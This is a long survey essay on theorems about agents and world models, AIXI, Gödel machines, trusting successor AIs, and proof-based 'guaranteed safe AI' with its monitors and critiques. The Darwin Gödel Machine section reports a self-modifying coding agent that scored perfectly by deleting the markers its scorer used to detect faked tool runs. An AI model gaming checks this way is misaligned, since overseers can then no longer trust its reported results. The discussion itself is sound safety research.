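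For any one agent, deeper tests soon stopped reducing the error. With 10,000 steps of training, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50, and 0.031 from depth 200 to 600. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves, because 10,000 steps allow about 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

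These agents were model-based, but the extraction procedure had access only to their choices, so this was a fair test of the procedure. The paper relies on the proof, rather than this test, for the claim that a model-free agent with similar skills would also contain a model.

### Random policies and average performance

Many trained systems choose partly at random, which the original proof does not allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to such systems, provided the failure rate is below one half. This kind of test needs that limit because a robot that tossed a fair coin to decide which way to turn would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the drawer.

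Randomness makes the bound looser. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.7, the permitted error after 1,000 trials is 0.020 instead of 0.015. After ten trials it is 0.34 instead of 0.15.

Cifuentes also shows that either-or goals with just two sequences, like those in the experiment, are enough to recover the probabilities without the bulky goals, provided the agent is deterministic and has a failure rate below one half. The error then shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the original bound. This makes it harder to dismiss the theorem as a result about agents with implausibly broad abilities.

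Nayebi replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over all the tests, which is closer to what the experiment measured. To get the estimate, Nayebi adds up the agent's probability of choosing "more than k" over every k, subtracts a half and divides by the number of trials, instead of looking for a single switch. An optimal robot at the sticking drawer chooses "more than k" for the seven values from 0 to 6, so the estimate is again 0.65.

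This version holds even if the agent fails some tests completely, but it limits only the model's average error, so the model may still be badly wrong in places. Deeper goals also help less, because the bound includes a term slightly larger than the average failure rate, and this term does not shrink as the number of trials grows. If an agent's average failure rate stays at 0.05, the bound on average error never falls below 0.05.

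### What the agent cannot see

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, near-optimal performance reveals the transition probabilities.

This is because the goals refer to the true state of the world, regardless of what the agent observes. A blindfolded robot that moved at random would eventually pull the drawer ten times without noticing, and without a deadline no method would do better. The only decision that matters is whether to turn left or right at the start, and to choose correctly the robot needs to know how often the drawer opens. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observed, and everything looked the same to it, the transition probabilities would not affect the best policy, so nobody could recover them from it.

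This result is compatible with Nayebi's claim that good performance under partial observation does not in general reveal the transition probabilities, because the two results use different goals. Nayebi's tests concern future observations, and two environments with different hidden workings can produce the same observations. Nayebi's theorem about memory therefore shows only that an agent must distinguish between certain histories, not that it contains the full table of transition probabilities.

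*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that sees its position but isn't told which of several versions of the environment it is in. The paper proves that if two versions require different actions at a place every good policy must pass through, a near-optimal agent's memory at that place must differ between the versions. A second theorem shows that if the memory is enough to estimate how well each action would do on a set of one-step prediction tests, one can decode from it an approximate model of the local transition probabilities. Most of this second result comes from its assumption, since a memory that supports those estimates already holds much of the information in a model of the next state.

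The experiment used model-free agents. A corridor led to a fork with one arm going up and the other down, and in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls were swapped. Agents without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, often because they dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time.

When an agent first reached the fork, a simple classifier could not identify the controls in force from the agent's internal state, because nothing had happened yet to reveal them. After an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. A decoder that predicted the next position at the fork was less accurate. Its error was 17% for one kind of agent with memory and 28% and 33% for the other two, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. The agents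 had clearly stored which controls they had, though this is only one bit of information about a very small world.

### What the model says about causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a related result about agents that must cope with changes in their environment. Suppose an agent decides from a patient's cough whether to diagnose flu. In an epidemic, more patients cough because more of them have flu, whereas smoky air makes more patients cough without giving more of them flu. An agent that adjusts correctly to both changes must have information about whether flu causes coughs or coughs cause flu, beyond how often the two occur together.

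The theorem concerns agents that perform well under every mixture of "local" changes, which alter a variable directly, whatever the values of the others. For almost all decision problems of the right kind, the optimal decisions under these changes determine the full causal structure of the variables that affect the payoff, along with their probabilities. As in the sticking drawer example, the proof mixes changes in varying proportions until the best decision flips, and the proportion at which it flips reveals a probability.

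If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the extraction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how spread out the payoffs are but not their average.

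The main restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment, so the result covers diagnosis but not treatment. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended it to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

An agent needs more information to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in an unchanged one. A table of transition probabilities can show how often flu and coughs will appear together at the next step, which is enough to plan for any goal as long as the world keeps working the same way. But Richens and colleagues show that such a table is almost always compatible with either direction of causation between two things that happen at the same time. The 2025 theorem therefore guarantees a model of what follows from the agent's own actions, but not a full causal model.

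It also doesn't guarantee answers to questions about what would have happened, as Nayebi proves. Suppose each of a drawer's two handles works half the time. In one kitchen, either both handles stick or neither does. In another, exactly one sticks at any moment. If the robot has just pulled the left handle and failed, the right one would have failed too in the first kitchen but worked in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both kitchens, so no test of the agent's ability to achieve goals can distinguish them.

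### Why no imperfect agent keeps one failure rate at every depth

Theorem 1 implies that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate world model, but only if it stays within that rate on sufficiently deep goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common kind of imperfect agent cannot meet that condition. The proof covers deterministic policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. If such a policy is suboptimal at a single task, a longer goal can require the agent to repeat that task, returning to the start each time, and its chance of success falls further below the best possible with each repetition. An agent with 95% of the best possible chance of succeeding once has less than 49% of the best possible chance of succeeding 14 times in a row, and less than 10% of the best possible chance of succeeding 45 times in a row. At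 some depth, the agent will exceed any given failure rate below 1.

Greater depth tightens the bound, while a higher failure rate loosens it. Suppose the weak task is a single sub-goal and each return to the start adds another sub-goal. Then (n − 1)(1 − δ), where n is the depth and δ is the failure rate, peaks at about 14, near depth 40. For a transition with a probability of 0.7, the theorem could never guarantee an error below about 0.17 for this agent, however deep the goals.

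The objection formally covers only policies that ignore history, although separate mistakes would compound in much the same way for many agents with memory. More importantly, the extraction requires good performance only on its own tests, so an agent can fail badly at some long tasks and still reveal a good model, as the agents in the 2025 experiment did.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying transitions one at a time. Their test offers the agent a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For ten pulls at the sticking drawer, an optimal robot first prefers the smaller number at r = 7, which places the probability between 7/11 and 8/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.68. For a certified transition, N trials and a failure rate below one half, the guarantee is

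|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With 100 trials, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.7, this bound gives 0.032, compared with 0.048 from Theorem 1. But its second term doesn't shrink as trials increase, so in this example Theorem 1's bound is tighter from about 300 trials onwards.

The certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input. It calculates the range of probabilities that would fit the agent's choices and issues a certificate only if the true value is in that range. Since the estimate is in the same range, it is nearly guaranteed to be accurate once the agent has passed. To check the robot's choices and issue a certificate, its owner must already know how often the drawer sticks. Lu and colleagues suggest that a simulator or logged data could provide this probability, and they present the method as an audit of where an agent is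 reliable.

As a demonstration, they placed objects in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification. This agent, too, planned with an explicit model.

A further theorem in the paper shows why evidence of competence matters. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good, so behaviour alone cannot identify the real environment.

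### What "contains" means

In their 2025 theorem, Richens and colleagues infer a model of the environment from an agent's policy and known goals. This complements two older procedures. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. To identify the model fully, Richens and colleagues need the agent's policy for many goals, just as inverse reinforcement learning needs the agent's policy in many environments to identify the goal fully.

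In this theorem, an agent contains a world model if its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities to within some error. The policy here includes what the agent would do for every goal in the tests, even goals nobody has given it. This result is stronger than the good regulator theorem because the recovered model predicts how the real environment will respond to actions. The theorem does not show that the agent uses these predictions, or that any part of it stores them in a usable form. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not establish that the agent plans with its model. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result more closely than "need", which can suggest that the agent uses the model.

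Suppose a giant lookup table listed the best first move for every test at the sticking drawer. The table would satisfy the theorem, and anyone who ran the extraction on it would find that the drawer opens about seven times in ten. But the person running the extraction would be doing the inference, and the table couldn't use that number to deal with a goal missing from its rows.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is correct if it means that any training method that produces such an agent also gives it information about the environment's transition probabilities. Learning to act well across many long tasks is therefore at least as hard as learning how the environment works, and where nobody can learn the transition probabilities, nobody can guarantee this competence. But the theorem does not show that engineers must build in a predictive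 component.

An extracted model can also differ from what the agent has learned. An agent might have learned the right probabilities but plan so badly that its choices don't reflect them. Examining its internal workings could then reveal more than the extraction does. An agent might also plan well with a false model. If a robot's choices would be nearly optimal in a kitchen where the drawer opened only four times in ten, the extraction would return a value near 0.4, however often the real drawer opened. Richens and colleagues prove that their error bound still holds in this case, but it then limits the extracted model's distance from the agent's own model instead of from the world.

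## The case for designing general AI from definitions and proofs

Richens and colleagues start with a capable agent and work out what it must contain. Other researchers want to first define exactly what intelligence is and what counts as safe, and then build only systems they can prove meet those definitions. They object to training a system first and testing it afterwards, at least when the system is powerful, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet.

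*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. As engineers came to understand structures better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Although ChatGPT went through months of testing, users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also rest on assumptions that can stop being true. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without an accident and then become less safe because other drivers start driving more aggressively around it.

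### AIXI, a formula for the ideal agent

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for the best action an agent could take if it started with no knowledge of its environment. He called the agent AIXI. At step k, it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

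- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q is a guess about the environment. Given the agent's actions a₁…aₘ, it outputs the observations o and rewards r that the agent would receive. Only programs that reproduce the agent's whole history so far stay in the sum.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves the weight of a guess for every extra bit. Simple explanations count for more.
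- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until step m, the last step the agent plans for.
- Each Σ over an observation and a reward averages over what the environment might do next, and each max assumes that the agent will then respond as well as possible.
- arg max picks the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose a robot has opened a drawer 49 times without trouble, and only two programs fit its history. A 10-bit program makes the drawer open every time, and a 13-bit program makes it jam from the 50th pull. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the chance that the drawer opens again is 8/9. If opening it is worth 1 and asking the owner for help is worth a certain 0.8, AIXI pulls the drawer. If the drawer then jams, the shorter program no longer fits the history and is excluded. The real formula weighs every program that fits, and there are infinitely many.

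*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher average reward over all computable environments, when simpler environments are given more weight. Another agent may still do better in any single environment. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as this weighted average reward, and AIXI has the highest possible intelligence by that definition.

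In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI complete because it leaves the user almost nothing to fill in, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves open the choice of starting probabilities. But someone still has to choose U, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a bad choice can make the agent perform very badly. Suppose U gives very short programs to worlds in which a robot never earns another reward once it leaves its charging dock. As long as the robot earns a small reward at the dock, AIXI keeps it there and never collects the evidence that would prove those programs wrong. AIXI still meets the definition of optimal for that U.

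No computer can run AIXI. Some of the programs in the sum run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify all of them. This is Alan Turing's halting problem, and it means that nobody can work out exactly which programs belong in the sum. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves the stronger result that no program can even print a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that is sure to settle on the right one eventually. A program can do this for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, although nobody can tell when the guesses have settled.

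Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes a computable version, limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. The computation it needs for each action grows as t × 2^l, and for 100-bit programs 2^l is already about 10^30. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published an approximation of AIXI that needs much less computation and learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Jürgen Schmidhuber values AIXI mainly as a yardstick for practical systems.

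AIXI is also a useful test of the self claim. Its programs predict the result of any action, so it has a world model, but none of them has to represent an agent with goals. The reward comes from outside, and AIXI's own reasoning takes place outside the world it models. If AIXI counts as generally intelligent, the self claim fails for at least one ideal agent. But a real robot's computer is inside the world it has to predict, so AIXI doesn't settle whether the claim holds for embedded agents. An exact definition also isn't enough to make an agent predictable, since nobody can compute what AIXI would do.

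### Proving an improvement before making it

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes a design intended to run on a real computer. The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the machine's hardware, all of its starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which scores how well things go. It looks for new code and a proof that switching to that code now has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and searching further. When it finds both, the machine switches. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

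Suppose a delivery robot could install a faster route planner. Installation takes an hour and the planner saves two seconds per trip, so the robot recovers the lost time after 1,800 trips. It would have to prove from its axioms that it can expect more trips than that, that the new routes will be as good as the old ones, and that waiting for an even faster planner would not be better. This last requirement is why Schmidhuber says the machine cannot get stuck at a local maximum, where a small gain now blocks a bigger one later.

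The guarantee depends on the axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass up any real improvement that it cannot prove is one. In practice, a bigger difficulty is that the axioms have to cover how new code will affect success in the world. Nobody has such axioms even for a kitchen, and a general AI would need them for everything it might do.

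*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) drops the proof and tests each rewrite instead. It starts with one coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading and editing files. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, has them edit their own code, and tests the results on programming tasks. New agents that can still edit code go into the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because a weak agent sometimes has strong descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of real software problems from SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better tools and working methods.

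These are large gains, and no proof-based machine has achieved anything comparable. But a test score covers only the tasks in the test. In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from pretending that they had run a software tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect the pretence. A proof requirement would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with the score as its utility function could have proved that removing the markers would raise it.

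Later systems still rely on trial and error. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of judging a change by its long-run effects. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the more recent Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes the changes.

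In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin brings proof back in a smaller role by requiring every self-modification to come with a proof of some chosen property. Proving such a property is much easier than proving that the change is an improvement. A coding agent could test whether a rewrite of its own code makes it better, but it would still have to prove that the rewritten agent cannot delete files outside its folder.

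### Trusting a successor

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wanted to know how an AI could justifiably trust a more capable version of itself. Small risks add up if a system rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite independently had a 99% chance of preserving what the system's designers wanted, the chance that all of 100 rewrites would preserve it would be about 37%. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares set out the problem in *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015).

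Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee each of its moves, and a system likewise cannot foresee each action of a successor that is better at choosing actions. It has to reason about the successor in general terms. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the rule researchers in this field adopted: refer to the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "every action the successor takes will be safe", rather than listing them.

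Suppose robot A acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering switching on a faster robot, B, which follows the same rule in T. A can read B's code and confirm that B will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A also needs the principle that whatever T proves safe is safe. A already seems to accept this principle, since it acts on T's proofs. But A has to prove the principle in T, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes that impossible unless T proves every action safe, which would make T useless for telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

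Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. Here P can be any statement, such as "driving off the balcony is safe". The proof assumes that T proves "if T proves P, then P", and uses a self-referential sentence, L, which means "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of P.
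2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Putting the two together, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is L, so T has proved L.
5. By step 1, T therefore proves P.

If A could prove the trust principle for every action, then T would prove every action safe, including the one in the balcony example. B's proofs would then give no evidence of safety. A can still check any particular proof that B shows it, but it cannot approve all of B's future proofs in advance.

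A can get round this by using a stronger system than B does, for example T plus an axiom that T's proofs are trustworthy. B's successor must then use a weaker system than B, so each generation can prove less than the one before. A robot that began with ten such axioms could approve only ten generations. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that learns to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. It avoids the obstacle by giving up certainty, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

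Fallenstein and Soares studied proofs because they had no better formal model of abstract reasoning, and they did not expect real AI systems to act on proofs alone. MIRI later moved away from such work. In 2017 it began a new line of research, most of which it kept private, and at the end of 2020 it announced that this had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought technical work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed before powerful AI arrived. Its remaining theory team left that year. The Löb obstacle was not the reason for the change, and no theorem had shown the programme to be hopeless.

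### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about the effects of an AI's outputs, not about how the AI reasons. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Each part can be more or less rigorous.

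| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | causal models that experts have fully audited |
| Specification | the intuitions of a group of human judges | hand-written logic covering a wide range of harms |
| Verifier | improvised tests | a proven limit on the chance of failure |

In this approach, the people checking the AI have the world model. The AI itself might have one too, or it might be a model-free network whose workings nobody understands. The approach therefore does not depend on the claim that general AI needs a world model, but it does imply that somebody must have one to guarantee results. Without one, a verifier can prove that a robot will send a certain command to its arm, but not that the arm will avoid hitting a glass.

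One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose specification includes cleaning, fetching things and moving safely around people. Its world model covers different home layouts and the robot's physical limits. These descriptions are in English, and turning them into mathematics is most of the work.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model. Their first answer is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Even with a flawless proof, this guarantee can be very weak. Over a thousand steps, it is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

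They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to model accurately. This is less convincing, because a harmful plan requires good predictions along only one path, while a safety proof needs a model that includes every path to harm. Under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the model extracted from a very capable agent can still omit a one-in-a-thousand accident, which may be the accident the specification is about.

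### Whether proofs reach the physical world

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and the physical world is not one. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but it did not cover the parachute, the dust or a faulty transistor. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

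Dickson finds the same gap in biology. One proposal is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make anything dangerous. But in 2022 a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus can take years to cause harm. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden changes.

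Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may be impossible to predict a temperature to the nearest degree but easy to show that it will stay below 50. A model that allows for everything that could happen, and some things that couldn't, is called a sound overapproximation.

A robot sharing a kitchen with a toddler could use a world model that limits how far the child can move without predicting where the child will go. The model might assume that the child can run in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second and can stop within half a second, the child covers at most 1 metre while it brakes, and the robot covers at most 0.25. A robot that starts to brake whenever the child is 1.25 metres away therefore provably never touches the child while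 moving. The proof doesn't require understanding how toddlers behave, but it does assume that the child stays under the speed limit, the camera sees the child and the floor is dry. In a small kitchen, the robot may also have to stand still for most of the day.

Ammann suggests a similar shortcut for viruses, checking every protein that a virus can make against every protein on the surface of human cells. If none of them lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. This check avoids simulating a whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson's examples include DNA inserted into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that DNA doesn't need a virus to get in.

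In case the model is wrong, Ammann would add a monitor that compares its predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving a whole day's behaviour safe. To address doubts about which machine is being tested, Ammann proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, welcomes monitors but argues that they would be unnecessary if the guarantee were real. But a guarantee that depends on assumptions is still worth having if something checks them, although it then protects people only as well as the monitor and the backup do.

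The harder cases involve people and open-ended harm. Another commenter asks how anyone could make a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which an AI might learn to exploit. If a proof had to allow for everything a person might do after reading a message, almost no message could be proved safe. Software that affects other software raises a similar problem. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a reader who sides with Dickson argues that it may be feasible to prove that a program does what its author wants, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. That second proof would need a model of every system the program might reach.

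Ammann accepts much of this. The approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, but Ammann does not think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe. The hope is to cover many uses with separate guarantees, each for a narrow task. This would be valuable, but it falls short of a guarantee about a general AI that talks to its owner and takes on any task it is given. Pei Wang goes further and says nobody can guarantee the safety of a mind that keeps adapting to new experience.

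### What machine-made proofs change

Until recently, the work required to find proofs was a strong objection to this approach. The operating-system core seL4 has a formal proof of correctness, and it withstood attacks by expert hackers on systems that used it, including a helicopter. But such proofs took a great deal of skilled labour, which grew quickly with the size of the program.

AI has removed much of that obstacle. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. OpenAI also released a version for the proof checker Lean. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check such a proof. Nobody therefore has to trust the AI that wrote it, or even follow its reasoning.

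The largest public test of this approach to safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that the agency had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for this purpose because he now expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

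In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. The original plan was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now thinks timely agreement is less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned call for applications in the physical world and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The programme ends in 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. For now, its main demonstrations concern software and hardware, where Dickson agrees that proofs work best.

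If a trained network has no safe limits on its behaviour, even a perfect prover cannot prove that it does. Steve Omohundro answers Dickson by proposing that people design systems they can verify, since Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a small example in which researchers extracted the method that a network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved that it always gives the right sum. Nobody has done this for a network with anything like general ability. Faster proof search doesn't help with Löb's theorem or AIXI either, because it cannot find a proof that doesn't exist or compute something uncomputable.

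Someone still has to specify what to prove. Specialists had agreed on a precise statement of the Unique Games Conjecture for two decades, but household safety has no such statement. A prover could establish that a robot never moves when a child is within reach, yet the robot might still be holding a pan of hot oil over the edge of the counter. Ammann expects that as proving gets easier, trust will depend increasingly on the specification and the assumptions, and wants AI tools to search for cases like the pan so that people can correct the specification. Such tools can suggest cases that nobody had thought of, but they cannot prove that they have found them all.

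## The case that a general mind must resemble a person's

The world model that Richens and colleagues recover from a capable agent leaves out the agent, including which action it will take, what it is trying to do and how long it needs to decide. Someone with the full table of transition probabilities for a kitchen could predict what would happen if the robot pulled the drawer, but not whether the robot was about to pull it. Supporters of the self claim think a general agent must also model itself, because it is one of the things that shape its world.

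### An agent inside the world it predicts

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he interacts with only through a screen and a controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and she is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of it. AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei, while any real robot is in Emmy's position.

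According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an agent that modelled its world in every detail would need a self-model as big as the whole agent. Minsky argued in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that this isn't a paradox, because a program can contain a complete description of its own code, with room left over for other work, and can use the description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. It can't analyse each of its own steps as it happens, because it would never get past the first. The agent's model can therefore contain its fixed rules, but not a running record of everything in its memory.

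Whether the agent needs such a model depends on how well it plans. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to take fish out of the freezer this morning to cook for dinner. A cooked dinner is worth 10, and spoiled fish is worth −5. A robot that could plan its whole day and keep to the plan would take the fish out and cook it. But if other jobs usually get in the way and the robot cooks the fish only three times in ten, taking it out is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 on average. The robot should then leave the fish in the freezer, but it needs information about its own habits to work that out.

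Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give this kind of reasoning a mathematical form. Their agent weighs hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. It revises the weights after every observation and also after every action of its own. From these weights come an environment model, which gives the probability of the next observation e after history h and action a, and a self-model, which gives the probability that the agent will take action a after history h. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the action with the highest value of

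Q(h, a) = E[(1 − γ)r + γV(hae)]

Here r is the next reward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over what the agent might observe next. V is the value the agent can expect from then on if it behaves as its self-model predicts. The fish robot would make a mistake if it set V to the value of perfect behaviour.

A self-model can also make up for short-sighted planning. If an agent plans k steps ahead, its self-model gradually learns to predict the resulting choices. Planning another k steps on top of those predictions is then like planning 2k steps, and the effective planning depth keeps growing as the process repeats. Under some further assumptions, the agent eventually chooses as well as one that plans without limit. Meulemans and colleagues show that further assumptions are needed by constructing a case in which an agent with a fixed k never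 reaches that level.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt that a self-model is strictly necessary. An agent that can plan without limit works out all its later actions for itself, so it ignores its self-model when it plans. One can also build an ordinary agent that behaves identically but has no hypotheses about itself, by giving it the finished environment model as its only hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues call this construction trivial and object that it hides the first agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, which matters if the agent uses that uncertainty to decide what to explore.

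The fish robot could use a similar trick. If it had a record that fish taken out in the morning has spoiled by evening seven times in ten, it would make the right decision without needing any information about itself. But the record would become wrong as soon as the robot got better at finishing its jobs, and so would every other record that its habits had affected. A robot that stored its habits separately would have to correct them in only one place. A self-model is therefore very useful for an agent that has limited foresight and keeps changing. This conclusion is weaker than the self claim. The self-model also predicts actions, so it need not represent any goals.

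### When self-knowledge gets in the way

An agent that knows too much about itself can find it harder to choose. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that may take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, so calculating what it would get if it took the $5 means dividing zero by zero.

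An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose a program searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "taking the five brings x, and taking the ten brings y", where x is greater than y. It takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. Let P be the sentence "taking the five brings $5, and taking the ten brings $0".

1. If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the five.
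2. P would then be true. Its first half is correct, and logic counts its second half as true because the program never takes the ten.
3. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.

Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, because the reasoning contains no mistake.

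Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by zero by requiring that the agent never be completely certain what it will do. Their agents can still get stuck in a routine for a related reason. Because such an agent treats its own actions as evidence, it may believe that departing from its routine would show that it lives in a terrible universe. It then never departs and never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed routine, there are beliefs that would make such an agent stick to it. AIXI can get stuck in much the same way, as with the robot that never leaves its charging dock, but an agent that models itself has an additional way to get stuck.

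### Answering questions about oneself

Minsky considered an object a model of something for an observer to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions about that thing. By this definition, a man who can say how tall he is must have a model of himself. To say what kind of thing he is, he has to describe that model in general terms, which requires a model of the model.

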